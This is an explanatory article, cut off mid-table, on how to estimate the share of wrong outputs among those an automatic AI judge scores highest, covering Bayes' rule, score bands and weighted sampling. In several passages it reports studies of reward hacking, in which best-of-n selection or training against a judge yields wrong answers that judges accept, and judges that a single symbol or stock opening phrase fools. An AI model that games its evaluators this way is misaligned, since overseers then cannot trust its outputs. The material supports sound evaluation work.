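# How to estimate a judge model's error rate among its highest-scored outputs

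## The question, the quantities and a worked example

An automatic judge is a program that scores the outputs of an AI system so that people don't have to read them all. The judge may be a language model instructed to grade answers, a reward model (a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer) or a suite of tests that a piece of code must pass. Developers set a cutoff and keep only the outputs that score at or above it, which they publish, show to users or use to train new models.

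*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) observes that tests, majority votes, language-model judges and reward models all accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, and that several judges often accept the same plausible wrong answer. Measuring how often this happens requires gold labels. A gold label is the expensive verdict, usually an expert's, that counts as the truth about an output. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats the human verdict as the ground truth, with a protocol fixed beforehand to settle disagreements between humans. Because such verdicts are costly, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) treats evaluation as a two-stage sample, in which the judge scores every output and people rate only some of them. The problem is to estimate, from tens or a few hundred gold labels, what share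 of the highest-scored outputs is wrong.

Research groups need this error rate to plan their experts' time. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 run of an AI agent on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures. The agent's built-in verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed, so they had to read about three answers for each correct one.

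Developers who train on high-scoring outputs need this error rate too, because the next model will learn from every wrong output above the cutoff. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three mathematics PhDs check 300 solutions that an automatic answer checker had accepted, 100 from each of three difficulty levels. The experts found 28% wrong at the easiest level, 35% at the middle one and 49% at the hardest. When two older open-weight language models checked 1,000 accepted solutions from each level, their estimates ranged from 6.7% to 24.4%, all below the experts' lowest rate, so either model would have been a poor substitute for the experts.

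Other audits report far lower error rates. For *VERDICT* (2026), a study of software that reads chemical structures from documents, a chemist checked 100 labels from the most trusted tier without knowing the tier, and found one wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the checkers that developers use in training, reports that at least 99% of the mathematical answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct. This differs sharply from the PhDs' results because the definition of "wrong" is different. A rule-based checker compares final answers, whereas Rao and colleagues describe accepted solutions that reach the right number through flawed reasoning. The definition can change the error rate considerably. In the Erdős study, only 13 of the 63 technically correct answers addressed the problem Erdős had meant to pose, and counting the other 50 as wrong raises the error rate from 68.5%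 to 93.5%. An auditor therefore has to write down the definition before buying any labels.

### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

The pool is the fixed, listed set of outputs the auditor wants an estimate for. The tail is the part of the pool that scores at or above the cutoff, which the judge accepts. The tail error rate is the share of outputs in the tail that are wrong by the gold label. It equals one minus precision, the share of accepted outputs that are right. The false-positive rate has the same numerator, the number of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, but divides it by the number of wrong outputs in the pool instead of the number of outputs in the tail.

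The name of a published rate doesn't reliably show which fraction the author means. Rao and colleagues define a "false positive rate" as the chance that the checker passes a wrong solution, but then use nearly the same name for a table of tail error rates found by their experts.

The tail error rate can be much higher than the false-positive rate. If a judge accepts 90% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and half of 1,000 outputs are right, it accepts 450 right outputs and 50 wrong ones. Its tail error rate is 50 out of 500, or 10%. If only 5% of the 1,000 outputs are right, the same judge accepts 45 of the 50 right outputs and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Its tail error rate is then 95 out of 140, or 68%, although its false-positive rate is still 10%.

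Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of acceptance given a wrong output into the chance of a wrong output given acceptance, covers the general case. Let *p* be the share of all outputs that are right, *s* the share of right outputs that the judge accepts, and *f* the false-positive rate. Then

tail error rate = (1 − *p*) × *f* / [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

The numerator is the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted, and the denominator is the share accepted. *Odds Law* (2026) restates this rule in a form that is easier to calculate mentally. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is right by *s*/*f*, which is 9 for the judge above, so even odds become 9 to 1. If only 5% of outputs are right, the odds go from 1 to 19 before acceptance to 9 to 19 after it. That means 19 of every 28 accepted outputs are wrong, which is again 68%.

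Real judges can have much lower ratios. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Iyengar found that eight language-model judges accepted an average of 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.8. If half the answers are right, the formula gives a tail error rate of 35%.

The same arithmetic applies to medical tests, and even trained people often get it wrong. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) describes a coronavirus test that detects 80% of infections and gives a negative result for 98% of uninfected people. If one person in ten is infected, 81.6% of positive results are correct, but if five in 10,000 are infected, only 2.0% are. In the study, 30 physicians and 56 students answered eight problems of this type, and at least 65% of participants got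 each one wrong.

The judge's overall acceptance rate does not reveal the problem either. When half the outputs are right, the judge in the worked example accepts exactly half, because the 50 wrong outputs it accepts offset the 50 right ones it rejects. This looks like perfect calibration. When 5% are right, it accepts 14%. Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge that accepts everything and so reports 100% accuracy however many outputs are right.

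An auditor cannot rely on looking up *s* and *f* for a judge and applying the formula, because the share *p* is usually unknown and the two rates do not carry over reliably from one use to another. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating the equivalents of *s* and 1 − *f* as stable properties of a medical test, but this is much less safe for judges. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed a coding benchmark's standard tests rose from 1.5% when the weak model Vicuna-7B wrote the programs to 31% when GPT-4o did. Labeling part of the tail and estimating its error rate directly is more dependable.

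### The running example

The following pool is invented. A judge has given 1,000 outputs a score of 0.90 or more, and the auditor wants to know how many of them are wrong. All of the pool lies above the cutoff, so pool and tail are the same thing. It divides into four score bands:

| Band | Judge score | Outputs | Share wrong | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 to 0.95 | 500 | 4% | 20 |
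| B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 300 | 8% | 24 |
| C | 0.98 to 0.995 | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| D | above 0.995 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| All | 0.90 or more | 1,000 | 9.9% | 99 |

The auditor knows the scores and the band sizes but not the values in the last two columns, and can obtain at most 100 gold labels. The error rate rises with the score, which can happen when outputs get top scores by exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

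The table doesn't determine the false-positive rate, which also depends on how many wrong outputs the judge scored below 0.90. If there were 891, the judge accepted 99 of 990 wrong outputs, a false-positive rate of 10%. If there were 9,801, the rate is 1%. The tail error rate is 9.9% in both cases, and the auditor can estimate it without looking at any rejected outputs.

### Choosing what to estimate

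The 9.9% error rate is the answer to one specific question, and a small change to the question, such as a different cutoff, can change the answer a lot. At a cutoff of 0.95, the tail holds 500 outputs, of which 79 (15.8%) are wrong. The error rate is 27.5% at 0.98 and 50% above 0.995. The auditor should choose the cutoff before the labels arrive, because choosing it afterwards from the same labels requires extra safeguards.

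Some developers keep a fixed number of outputs, the top *k*, instead of everything above a fixed score. In a finished pool without ties, the top 1,000 and the outputs scoring 0.90 or more are the same list. In the next batch, however, a cutoff of 0.90 might keep 1,400 outputs or 600, while the lowest score in the top 1,000 might be 0.87 or 0.93. The estimate should be based on the rule the developer will use for later batches.

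The gap is larger when a system generates *n* outputs for each prompt and keeps only the one with the highest score, a practice known as best-of-*n*. Iyengar proves that as *n* grows, the chance that the kept output is right approaches the precision at the very top of the score range, regardless of the average precision above the cutoff. A system that instead resamples until the judge accepts an output has the judge's ordinary precision, as *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) explains.

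In the running example, if each prompt's candidates were random draws from the pool, a winner out of 4 would be wrong 20% of the time. A winner out of 20 would be wrong 39% of the time, because 64% of those winners would come from band D. With very large *n*, the error rate would reach band D's own 50%. The 9.9% figure is therefore the wrong one to report for such a system. The remedy is to use a list of the winners, one per prompt, as the pool. This also gives every prompt equal weight, whereas a list of everything above the cutoff counts a prompt forty times if forty of its outputs score above it.

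The auditor must also decide whether to estimate the error rate for this pool or for outputs the same system will produce later. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, says the fixed set is the right target for auditing a given collection or comparing two models on the same problems, and the wider population is the right target when the items stand in for others like them. The choice changes the uncertainty of the estimate. Ye cites work on code evaluation, with repeated runs on each problem, in which the same interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

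*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) explains this by where the randomness comes from. In its account of survey sampling, each output in a finite pool is either right or wrong, and the only randomness is in which outputs are chosen for labeling. Labeling all 1,000 gives an error rate of 9.9% with no uncertainty. If the target is future outputs, the 1,000 are themselves a sample, so labeling all of them still leaves a typical error of about 0.9 percentage points. That figure assumes the generator, prompts and judge stay the same. If any of them changes, the old labels may no longer describe the new outputs, and no sampling formula can correct for that. Unless otherwise stated, the target in the running example is the pool of 1,000.

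### What a random sample provides

In a simple random sample of 100, every possible set of 100 outputs has the same chance of selection. In practice, a random number generator picks the outputs from the list. Taking the first 100 outputs, or the 100 that look most suspicious, doesn't guarantee this equal chance.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) separates what the labels alone establish from what random sampling adds. Suppose the auditor draws 100 outputs at random from a pool of 1,000, labels them and finds 10 wrong. The other 900 could all be right or all be wrong, so the labels alone show only that the pool's error rate is between 1% and 91%. The random draw justifies a narrower range because a random sample is unlikely to misrepresent the pool badly, and the auditor can calculate how unlikely.

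Over all the samples that the generator might have picked, the average share of wrong outputs is exactly the pool's 9.9%. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. Any single sample will miss by some amount, and the standard error is the typical size of the miss. For a simple random sample of *n* outputs from a pool of *N*, of which a share *e* is wrong, it is very nearly

standard error = √[(1 − *n*/*N*) × *e* × (1 − *e*) / *n*]

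The factor 1 − *n*/*N*, the finite-population correction, shrinks to zero as the labels cover more of the pool. With *n* = 100, *N* = 1,000 and *e* = 0.099, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. The auditor does not know *e*, so they use the sample's error rate instead.

A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in an estimate as a range. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. This percentage, called coverage, describes the procedure rather than any single range. A rough interval extends two standard errors to each side of the estimate. If 10 of the 100 labels come back wrong, it runs from about 4% to 16%. The rough method works badly when errors are few, since the interval can extend below zero. The 95% interval for the chemist's single error in 100 for *VERDICT* was lopsided, from 0.2% to 5.4%.

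A range of 4% to 16% is good enough for a developer who would accept a tail error rate of 25%, but a developer whose limit is 10% learns very little from it. Halving the standard error would take about 308 labels instead of 100. A simple random sample also allocates labels in proportion to band size, so about 50 of the 100 go to band A and only about five to band D, which holds 25 of the 99 wrong outputs.

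## Why wrong answers gather among the highest scores

In the running example, the 50 highest-scored outputs have the highest error rate, with half of them wrong. Several ordinary processes can concentrate errors at the top of a score range, even though a useful judge should give its highest scores to good outputs. The most basic of these processes requires only a noisy judge.

### Selecting on a noisy score

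Suppose each output has a true quality, and the judge's score equals that quality plus an error unrelated to it. An output can then score high because it is good, because the judge overrates it, or both. The highest-scored outputs will therefore be overrated on average, even if the judge's errors average zero across the whole pool.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case in which quality and error are independent and both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. If both have an average of zero,

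expected quality = score × *V* / (*V* + *W*)

where *V* is the variance of quality and *W* is the variance of the error (variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread). When the two variances are equal, the expected quality is half the score. An output that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, and an output that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. The judge overrates the first by 1 point on average and the second by 2, but the second is still the better choice.

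In this model, the error rate falls steadily as the score rises, even though the highest scores exaggerate quality the most. If both variances are 1 and an output counts as wrong when its quality is below zero, half of all outputs are wrong. The error rate is 24% among outputs that score 1, 8% among those that score 2, and 0.2% among those that score 4.

A very high score is good evidence of high quality only if large errors are very rare. Under the normal distribution, a score of 8 is far more likely to come from a quality of 4 and an error of 4 than from an average output and an error of 8. When the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score usually comes from a huge error on an ordinary output. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size grows.

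*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavy tail compared with quality, raising the cutoff for which outputs a developer keeps eventually brings their average quality back to the average of all outputs. In that case, the highest scores carry almost no information about quality. If the error is independent and light-tailed, as a normal error is, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality above the cutoff keeps rising.

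Most judges have a maximum score, so their errors can't be strictly heavy-tailed, but a rare glitch has a similar effect. Suppose the judge described above also adds 10 points to one output in 1,000, regardless of quality. Only about 1% of outputs scoring between 3 and 4 are wrong. Above 7, nearly every output got its score because of the glitch, and 49% are wrong, almost the same share as in the whole pool.

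Real judges have had glitches of this kind. *Checking the Checkers* reports tests in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase was enough for a judge to accept a response. The average false-positive rate on such responses was 81% for Llama-3-70B and 67% for Qwen2.5-72B, but 15% for GPT-4o and 6% for o1. An auditor who labels only the outputs on which the judge seems unsure would miss any of these errors that the judge makes confidently.

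Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, including those that one of the models gave to 16,000 texts generated by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Light tails are not enough for the favorable result, which also requires the error to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is. They give an example in which every error is light-tailed and averages zero at each level of quality, but selecting the highest scores still fails. Quality has a standard deviation of 1. The judge makes errors only on outputs whose quality is within 1 point of the average, and those errors have a standard deviation of 2. About one output in 800 is then a mediocre one that scores above 6, whereas only one in a billion has a quality above 6.

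The experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that something of this sort happens in practice. The researchers used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then ran best-of-*n* selection with a small model as the judge and checked the winners' quality with the large model. Quality first rose with *n* and then fell, following the curve

quality = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*), with *d* = √[ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*]

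Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual output, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each reward model. Quality peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and then declines. The group chose this curve using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Independent normal errors can't produce the decline, because expected quality would always rise with the score. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent.

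Those experiments used GPT-3-era models, but later work describes the same pattern. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that best-of-*n* accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rises and then falls as *n* grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-*n*.

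The decline doesn't appear in every measured range. Iyengar tested a score that combines many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, the top-scored answer was right 86% to 93% of the time with 4 to 64 candidates per problem, compared with about 81% for a random choice among the answers a judge accepted. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the top-scored answer was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than a single judge's verdict (46% to 49%). An auditor can't tell from theory alone whether the error rate falls, stays level or rises towards the top of the range, and so has to measure it.

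### Agreement across prompts and within them

Developers often vet a judge by calculating the correlation between its scores and reference ratings over a whole dataset. A judge can do fairly well on this measure and still be poor at choosing among answers to the same prompt.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. GPT-5 scored four candidate answers to each prompt from 0 to 100, and the paper compared these scores with stored reference ratings. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers, but only 0.27 after removing differences between prompts. Choosing the answer with the highest GPT-5 score achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have achieved over a random one. That answer was the best of the four 32% of the time, compared with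 about 25% for a random pick.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference ratings. In both sets, every answer to some prompts scored low and every answer to others scored high. This raises the overall correlation but doesn't help choose between answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time.

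Having a judge compare answers directly can recover some of the information lost when it scores each one separately. When GPT-5 compared two answers this way, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the captured improvement rose from 21% to 61%, but a stricter test with four candidates and a limited budget did not reproduce this gain. The choice of judge also matters. On a shared set of 500 prompts, all five judges had a lower correlation within prompts than overall, but GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and captured 69% of the possible improvement, compared with 0.23 and 19% for Llama-3.3-70B.

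Landesberg measured ratings of chat answers rather than error rates, but the distinction also applies to the tail error rate. A fixed cutoff applied to many prompts partly selects easy prompts, whose answers are mostly right, which keeps the error rate down. Best-of-*n* selection keeps one answer for every prompt, easy or hard, so only the judge's ranking within each prompt can lower the error rate. We can therefore infer little about the error rate among the winners from a good overall correlation.

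### Hard prompts and repeated attempts

Many systems try a prompt repeatedly until the judge accepts an answer. For any single prompt, repetition doesn't change the chance that an accepted answer is right, but it increases the share of hard prompts among the accepted answers. Easy prompts get an accepted answer almost at once, while hard prompts get one only after many attempts, and their accepted answers are much more likely to be wrong.

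An invented example shows the size of the effect. A judge accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Half the prompts are easy, with 50% of the model's answers right, and half are hard, with 2% right. By Bayes' rule, 5% of accepted answers to easy prompts are wrong, compared with 71% of accepted answers to hard prompts. If the system keeps the first accepted answer to each prompt, the results are:

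| Attempts allowed | Easy prompts with an accepted answer | Hard prompts with an accepted answer | Tail error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 7% | 12% |
| 4 | 95% | 25% | 19% |
| 16 | 100% | 68% | 32% |
| 64 | 100% | 99% | 38% |

The model and the judge are the same in every row. The tail error rate triples only because more hard prompts enter the tail.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They had models write programs for two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, with at least 200 attempts per problem on the first and 50 on the second. The standard tests acted as the judge, and a much larger set of tests provided the gold labels. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts, sharply for Llama-3.1-70B and more gradually for the Code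 Llama models. The problems were largely either easy or hard, and most of the wrong programs accepted in later attempts were for the hard ones. The true error rates may be higher than measured, because some code that passes every test would still fail a maintainer's review.

These errors limit the accuracy that resampling can reach. If every prompt has an accepted answer and 10% of those answers are wrong, the system's accuracy cannot exceed 90%, however many samples it draws. The limit was lower for weaker models because more of their accepted programs were wrong. Even with unlimited resampling, some of these models could not have matched GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

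Stroebl and colleagues also calculated that if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit is five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computing. All of this evidence comes from short coding problems with human-written tests, and a minority of problems with poor tests caused much of the effect.

Stroebl and colleagues found that the tail error rate falls as the model's ability rises. Iyengar measured the false-positive rate, which rises with ability. The standard tests pass 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's. The two findings are compatible because the tail error rate also depends on the ratio of wrong programs to right ones, which is lower for a stronger model. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of Vicuna-7B's programs and 90% of GPT-4o's are right, and that all right programs pass. Then 12% of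 Vicuna-7B's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's.

The expert audit of mathematics solutions by Rao and colleagues provides human-labeled evidence. The model Qwen3-8B produced up to eight solutions per problem, and the number of attempts needed defines three difficulty levels. The easiest level contains problems with both an accepted and a rejected solution in the first two attempts. At the middle level, the first acceptance came on the third or fourth attempt, and at the hardest level, it came between the fifth and the eighth. Each sampled solution went to one expert, who did not know its level.

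| Evaluator | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics PhDs | 28% wrong | 35% wrong | 49% wrong |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% wrong | 18.4% wrong | 24.4% wrong |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% wrong | 9.5% wrong | 12.6% wrong |

With 100 labels per level, the rise from 28% to 35% could easily be chance, because the standard error of the difference is 6.5 percentage points. The rise from 28% to 49% is about three standard errors, so chance is a much less likely explanation. Both model judges also found more errors at the harder levels, but one found them at about half the experts' rates and the other at about a quarter, even though the judges were instructed to fail any solution with unsound reasoning, even if its final answer was right. Only one expert read each solution, so the study can't measure how often the experts would have disagreed.

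In a separate experiment, Rao and colleagues planted the judge's errors themselves by replacing 20% of the reference answers with "0", so that the checker would accept a wrong solution if it ended in zero. Llama-3.1-8B produced a solution matching a false answer in 4.3% of samples with two attempts per problem and in 28.1% with 16. The checker was the same in both cases, so the increase came from the extra attempts.

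### Training against the judge

Selection can only pick from the errors that a model already makes, but training can change which errors it makes. If developers reward a model for answers that the judge accepts, the model may learn to produce right answers, or wrong ones that the judge is likely to accept.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on GSM8K. The model answered each training question four times and judged its own answers without seeing the solution. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and repeated the process once. Zhou checked the results on 1,319 separate test questions by comparing the model's final answers with the correct ones, which neither the model nor the judge saw.

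Averaged over three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91. By Bayes' rule, the tail error rate rose much less, from about 72% to about 79%, because most accepted answers were already wrong before training. An auditor who tracked only the tail error rate would have seen a modest change, even though the judge had come to accept nearly every answer.

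A control experiment suggests that the judge's rewards caused the inflation. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the correct solution, the judge's inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter than before and cleanly laid out, but they contained arithmetic errors rather than formatting tricks.

Other judges also accepted more of these wrong answers, although the model had never trained against them:

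| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Requiring three judges to agree helped less than it could have because their mistakes overlapped. All three accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their mistakes were independent. When Zhou used the three judges' agreement as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Mistakes overlap among frontier models as well as small ones. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine frontier judges together provide about as much information as two independent ones.

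Changing the judging procedure worked much better than adding judges. In a test on 128 questions, Qwen3-4B still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when it was told to recompute the solution before judging. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, even though it could see the proposed answer throughout. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate in solving the questions, which was about 7% here.

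Zhou also had the judge solve the problems without seeing the proposed answers and accept only answers that exactly matched its own. On the full test set after training, this judge accepted 1.0% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. This implies a tail error rate of about 4%, compared with 79% for the ordinary judge on the same outputs. The method works only when the judge can solve the problems and a program can check for exact matches, which rules out most essays and open-ended advice.

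The gap between acceptance and accuracy also grew without any training, when the judge chose among more candidates. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and picked the one it rated best. Increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 16 raised the share of its choices that the judge accepted from about 47% to 88%, but raised the share that passed the hidden tests only from 27% to 29%. With 16 candidates, at least two-thirds of the choices it accepted were therefore wrong. Writing its own solution first made this small judge slightly worse, since most of its solutions were wrong, but it helped every larger judge that Zhou tried.

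The largest figures come from a setting chosen to expose the problem. Zhou suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low, which left many wrong answers for training to exploit. When the model was allowed to reason, its accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy shrank from 0.74 to about 0.1. No inflation appeared on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model mostly answered correctly. The trained models had at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the training experiments used grade-school mathematics, so the percentages should not be applied directly to frontier models or other tasks.

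The outcome can vary even between runs that differ only in their random seeds. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82 in three of five runs and did not increase in the other two. Gold labels from one run are therefore a poor guide to the error rate in another.

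## Drawing the sample: simple, stratified and weighted designs

Because error rates differ between pools, and even between training runs, an auditor usually has to label a fresh sample from the pool being audited. The sampling design determines which outputs the experts read and how much each label counts. The auditor can draw one random sample from the whole tail, draw separate random samples within score bands, or give every output its own probability of selection. In each case, every output needs a known chance of selection above zero, called its inclusion probability. The auditor needs this probability to work out how many outputs each labeled one represents.

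### One random sample of the tail

To draw a simple random sample, the auditor assigns a random number to each of the 1,000 outputs, sorts the list by that number and sends the first 100 to the experts. The estimate is the share of labeled outputs that are wrong. Its standard error in the running example is 2.83 percentage points, by the formula given earlier. The designs below are easier to describe by their variance, the square of the standard error.

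This design uses no information about where the errors are, so misleading judge scores can't bias the estimate. But the mix of outputs in the sample depends on chance. The sample contains five outputs from band D on average, but it can easily contain two or eight. Half of the outputs in band D are wrong, so this variation alone changes the estimate.

### Separate samples within score bands

Judge scores can remove some of this luck. The auditor divides the pool into score bands, decides how many labels each band will get, and draws a simple random sample within each. Statisticians call the bands strata and the design stratified sampling. The estimate adds up the bands' error rates, each multiplied by the band's share of the pool:

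estimate = sum over bands of (*N*ₕ/*N*) × *e*ₕ

variance = sum over bands of (*N*ₕ/*N*)² × (1 − *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ) × *e*ₕ × (1 − *e*ₕ) / *n*ₕ

Here *N* is the number of outputs in the pool, *N*ₕ is the number in band *h*, and *n*ₕ is the number of labels given to that band. In the first formula, *e*ₕ is the error rate among the band's labeled outputs. In the second, *e*ₕ is the band's true error rate, for which the auditor substitutes the rate among its labeled outputs.

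Allocating labels in proportion to band size (50, 30, 15 and 5) reduces the standard error in the running example from 2.83 to 2.65 points. Variance falls by 13%, which is equivalent to adding about 13 labels.

The multiplication by band size becomes essential when the sample contains extra suspicious outputs. Suppose the auditor takes 25 outputs from each band, and the experts find 1, 2, 5 and 12 errors. The plain average is 20 errors in 100 labels, or 20%, about twice the true rate. The average is too high because band D supplies a quarter of the labels but only a twentieth of the pool. With the correct weights, the estimate is

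0.50 × 4% + 0.30 × 8% + 0.15 × 20% + 0.05 × 48% = 9.8%

Collecting more labels in the same proportions would not remove the bias in the plain average. The estimate would still average 20.5% over repeated samples, but with less variation around that wrong value. The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Choi and colleagues warn that auditing too many low-confidence outputs under-represents the errors among confident ones. In the running example, an auditor who drew mostly from band A and took a plain average would report an error rate close to 4%.

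Banding works even if the scores are poor estimates of the chance of error, because it uses them only to sort outputs into groups. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* by simulating audits on data that people had already fully labeled. One dataset covered 19 question-answering systems, each with 1,000 answers that people had checked against the cited evidence. With 50 labels per system, ten score bands reduced the mean squared error by 32% to 66% compared with a simple random sample. On three datasets of human preferences, the reduction was 6% to 36% at the same sampling rate. In tests with larger samples, bands based on randomly shuffled scores gave no benefit but did almost no harm. The bands in this study covered the full range of scores, so banding may help less in a tail where all the scores are high.

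### A separate probability for each output

Bands treat all their members alike. An auditor with more detailed information can give output *i* its own inclusion probability, *π*ᵢ. For each output, a computer generates a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the output if the number is below *π*ᵢ. The auditor then gives each labeled output a sampling weight of 1/*π*ᵢ, the number of outputs it stands for. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator adds up the weights of the labeled errors and divides by the size of the pool:

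estimate = (1/*N*) × sum over labeled errors of 1/*π*ᵢ

variance = (1/*N*²) × sum over all errors in the pool of (1/*π*ᵢ − 1)

The variance formula holds when items are selected independently. The auditor can't see all the errors in the pool, so they estimate the second sum by summing (1/*π*ᵢ) × (1/*π*ᵢ − 1) over the labeled errors.

The band estimate is a special case of this estimator. With 25 labels per band, the inclusion probabilities are 1/20, 1/12, 1/6 and 1/2, so each error counts as 20, 12, 6 or 2 outputs. The weighted errors from above add up to 20 + 24 + 30 + 24 = 98 wrong outputs, which is again 9.8%.

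Selecting each output independently makes the number of labels random. If every output has a 0.1 probability of selection, 1,000 outputs yield 100 labels on average, but the number typically differs from that by nine or ten. That variation adds noise to the estimate. For example, if every output is wrong and 110 are selected, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the error rate is 110%. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, prefer bands partly because bands fix the number of labels in advance.

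The self-normalized, or Hájek, estimator avoids this by dividing by the total weight of the labeled outputs instead of *N*:

estimate = (sum of 1/*π*ᵢ over labeled errors) / (sum of 1/*π*ᵢ over all labeled outputs)

variance ≈ (1/*N*²) × sum over all outputs of (*z*ᵢ − *e*)² × (1/*π*ᵢ − 1)

where *z*ᵢ is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, and *e* is the pool's error rate. This estimate can't exceed 100%. It has a slight bias in small samples, but it is usually more precise. With equal probabilities of 0.1, the standard error is 2.98 points for Horvitz-Thompson and 2.83 for Hájek, the same as for a simple random sample.

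### Why the best probabilities follow a square root

*Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (Kang, Gan and colleagues, 2020) proves that the best inclusion probabilities are proportional to the square root of the chance that an output is wrong. Making them proportional to the chance itself samples the most suspicious outputs too heavily. The paper deals with searching large datasets for rare items, such as video frames containing hummingbirds, but the same mathematics applies to errors.

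The rule follows from the Horvitz-Thompson variance. Let *a*ᵢ be the chance that output *i* is wrong, based on what the auditor knows before labeling. The expected variance is then

(1/*N*²) × sum over all outputs of *a*ᵢ × (1/*π*ᵢ − 1)

and the probabilities must add up to the label budget *n*. A tiny increase in *π*ᵢ lowers this sum at a rate of *a*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ². If that rate were higher for one output than for another, the auditor could reduce the variance by moving some probability from the second to the first. At the best allocation, *a*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ² is therefore the same for every output, and so

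*π*ᵢ = *n* × √*a*ᵢ / (sum of √*a*ⱼ over all outputs)

If an output's calculated inclusion probability is above 1, the auditor sets it to 1 and shares the remaining budget among the other outputs by the same rule. Among those, an output that is four times as likely to be wrong as another gets twice the inclusion probability.

The table applies several rules to the running example, with an average of 100 labels. The second and third rows assume the auditor already knows each band's true error rate. In the last row, the auditor estimates each band's error rate as 1 minus the judge's score at the middle of the band. This is a bad estimate here because the error rate rises with the score.

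| Probability proportional to | Band A | Band B | Band C | Band D | Standard error, Horvitz-Thompson | Standard error, Hájek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all equal) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 2.98 | 2.83 |
| Chance of error | 0.040 | 0.081 | 0.202 | 0.505 | 2.98 | 2.95 |
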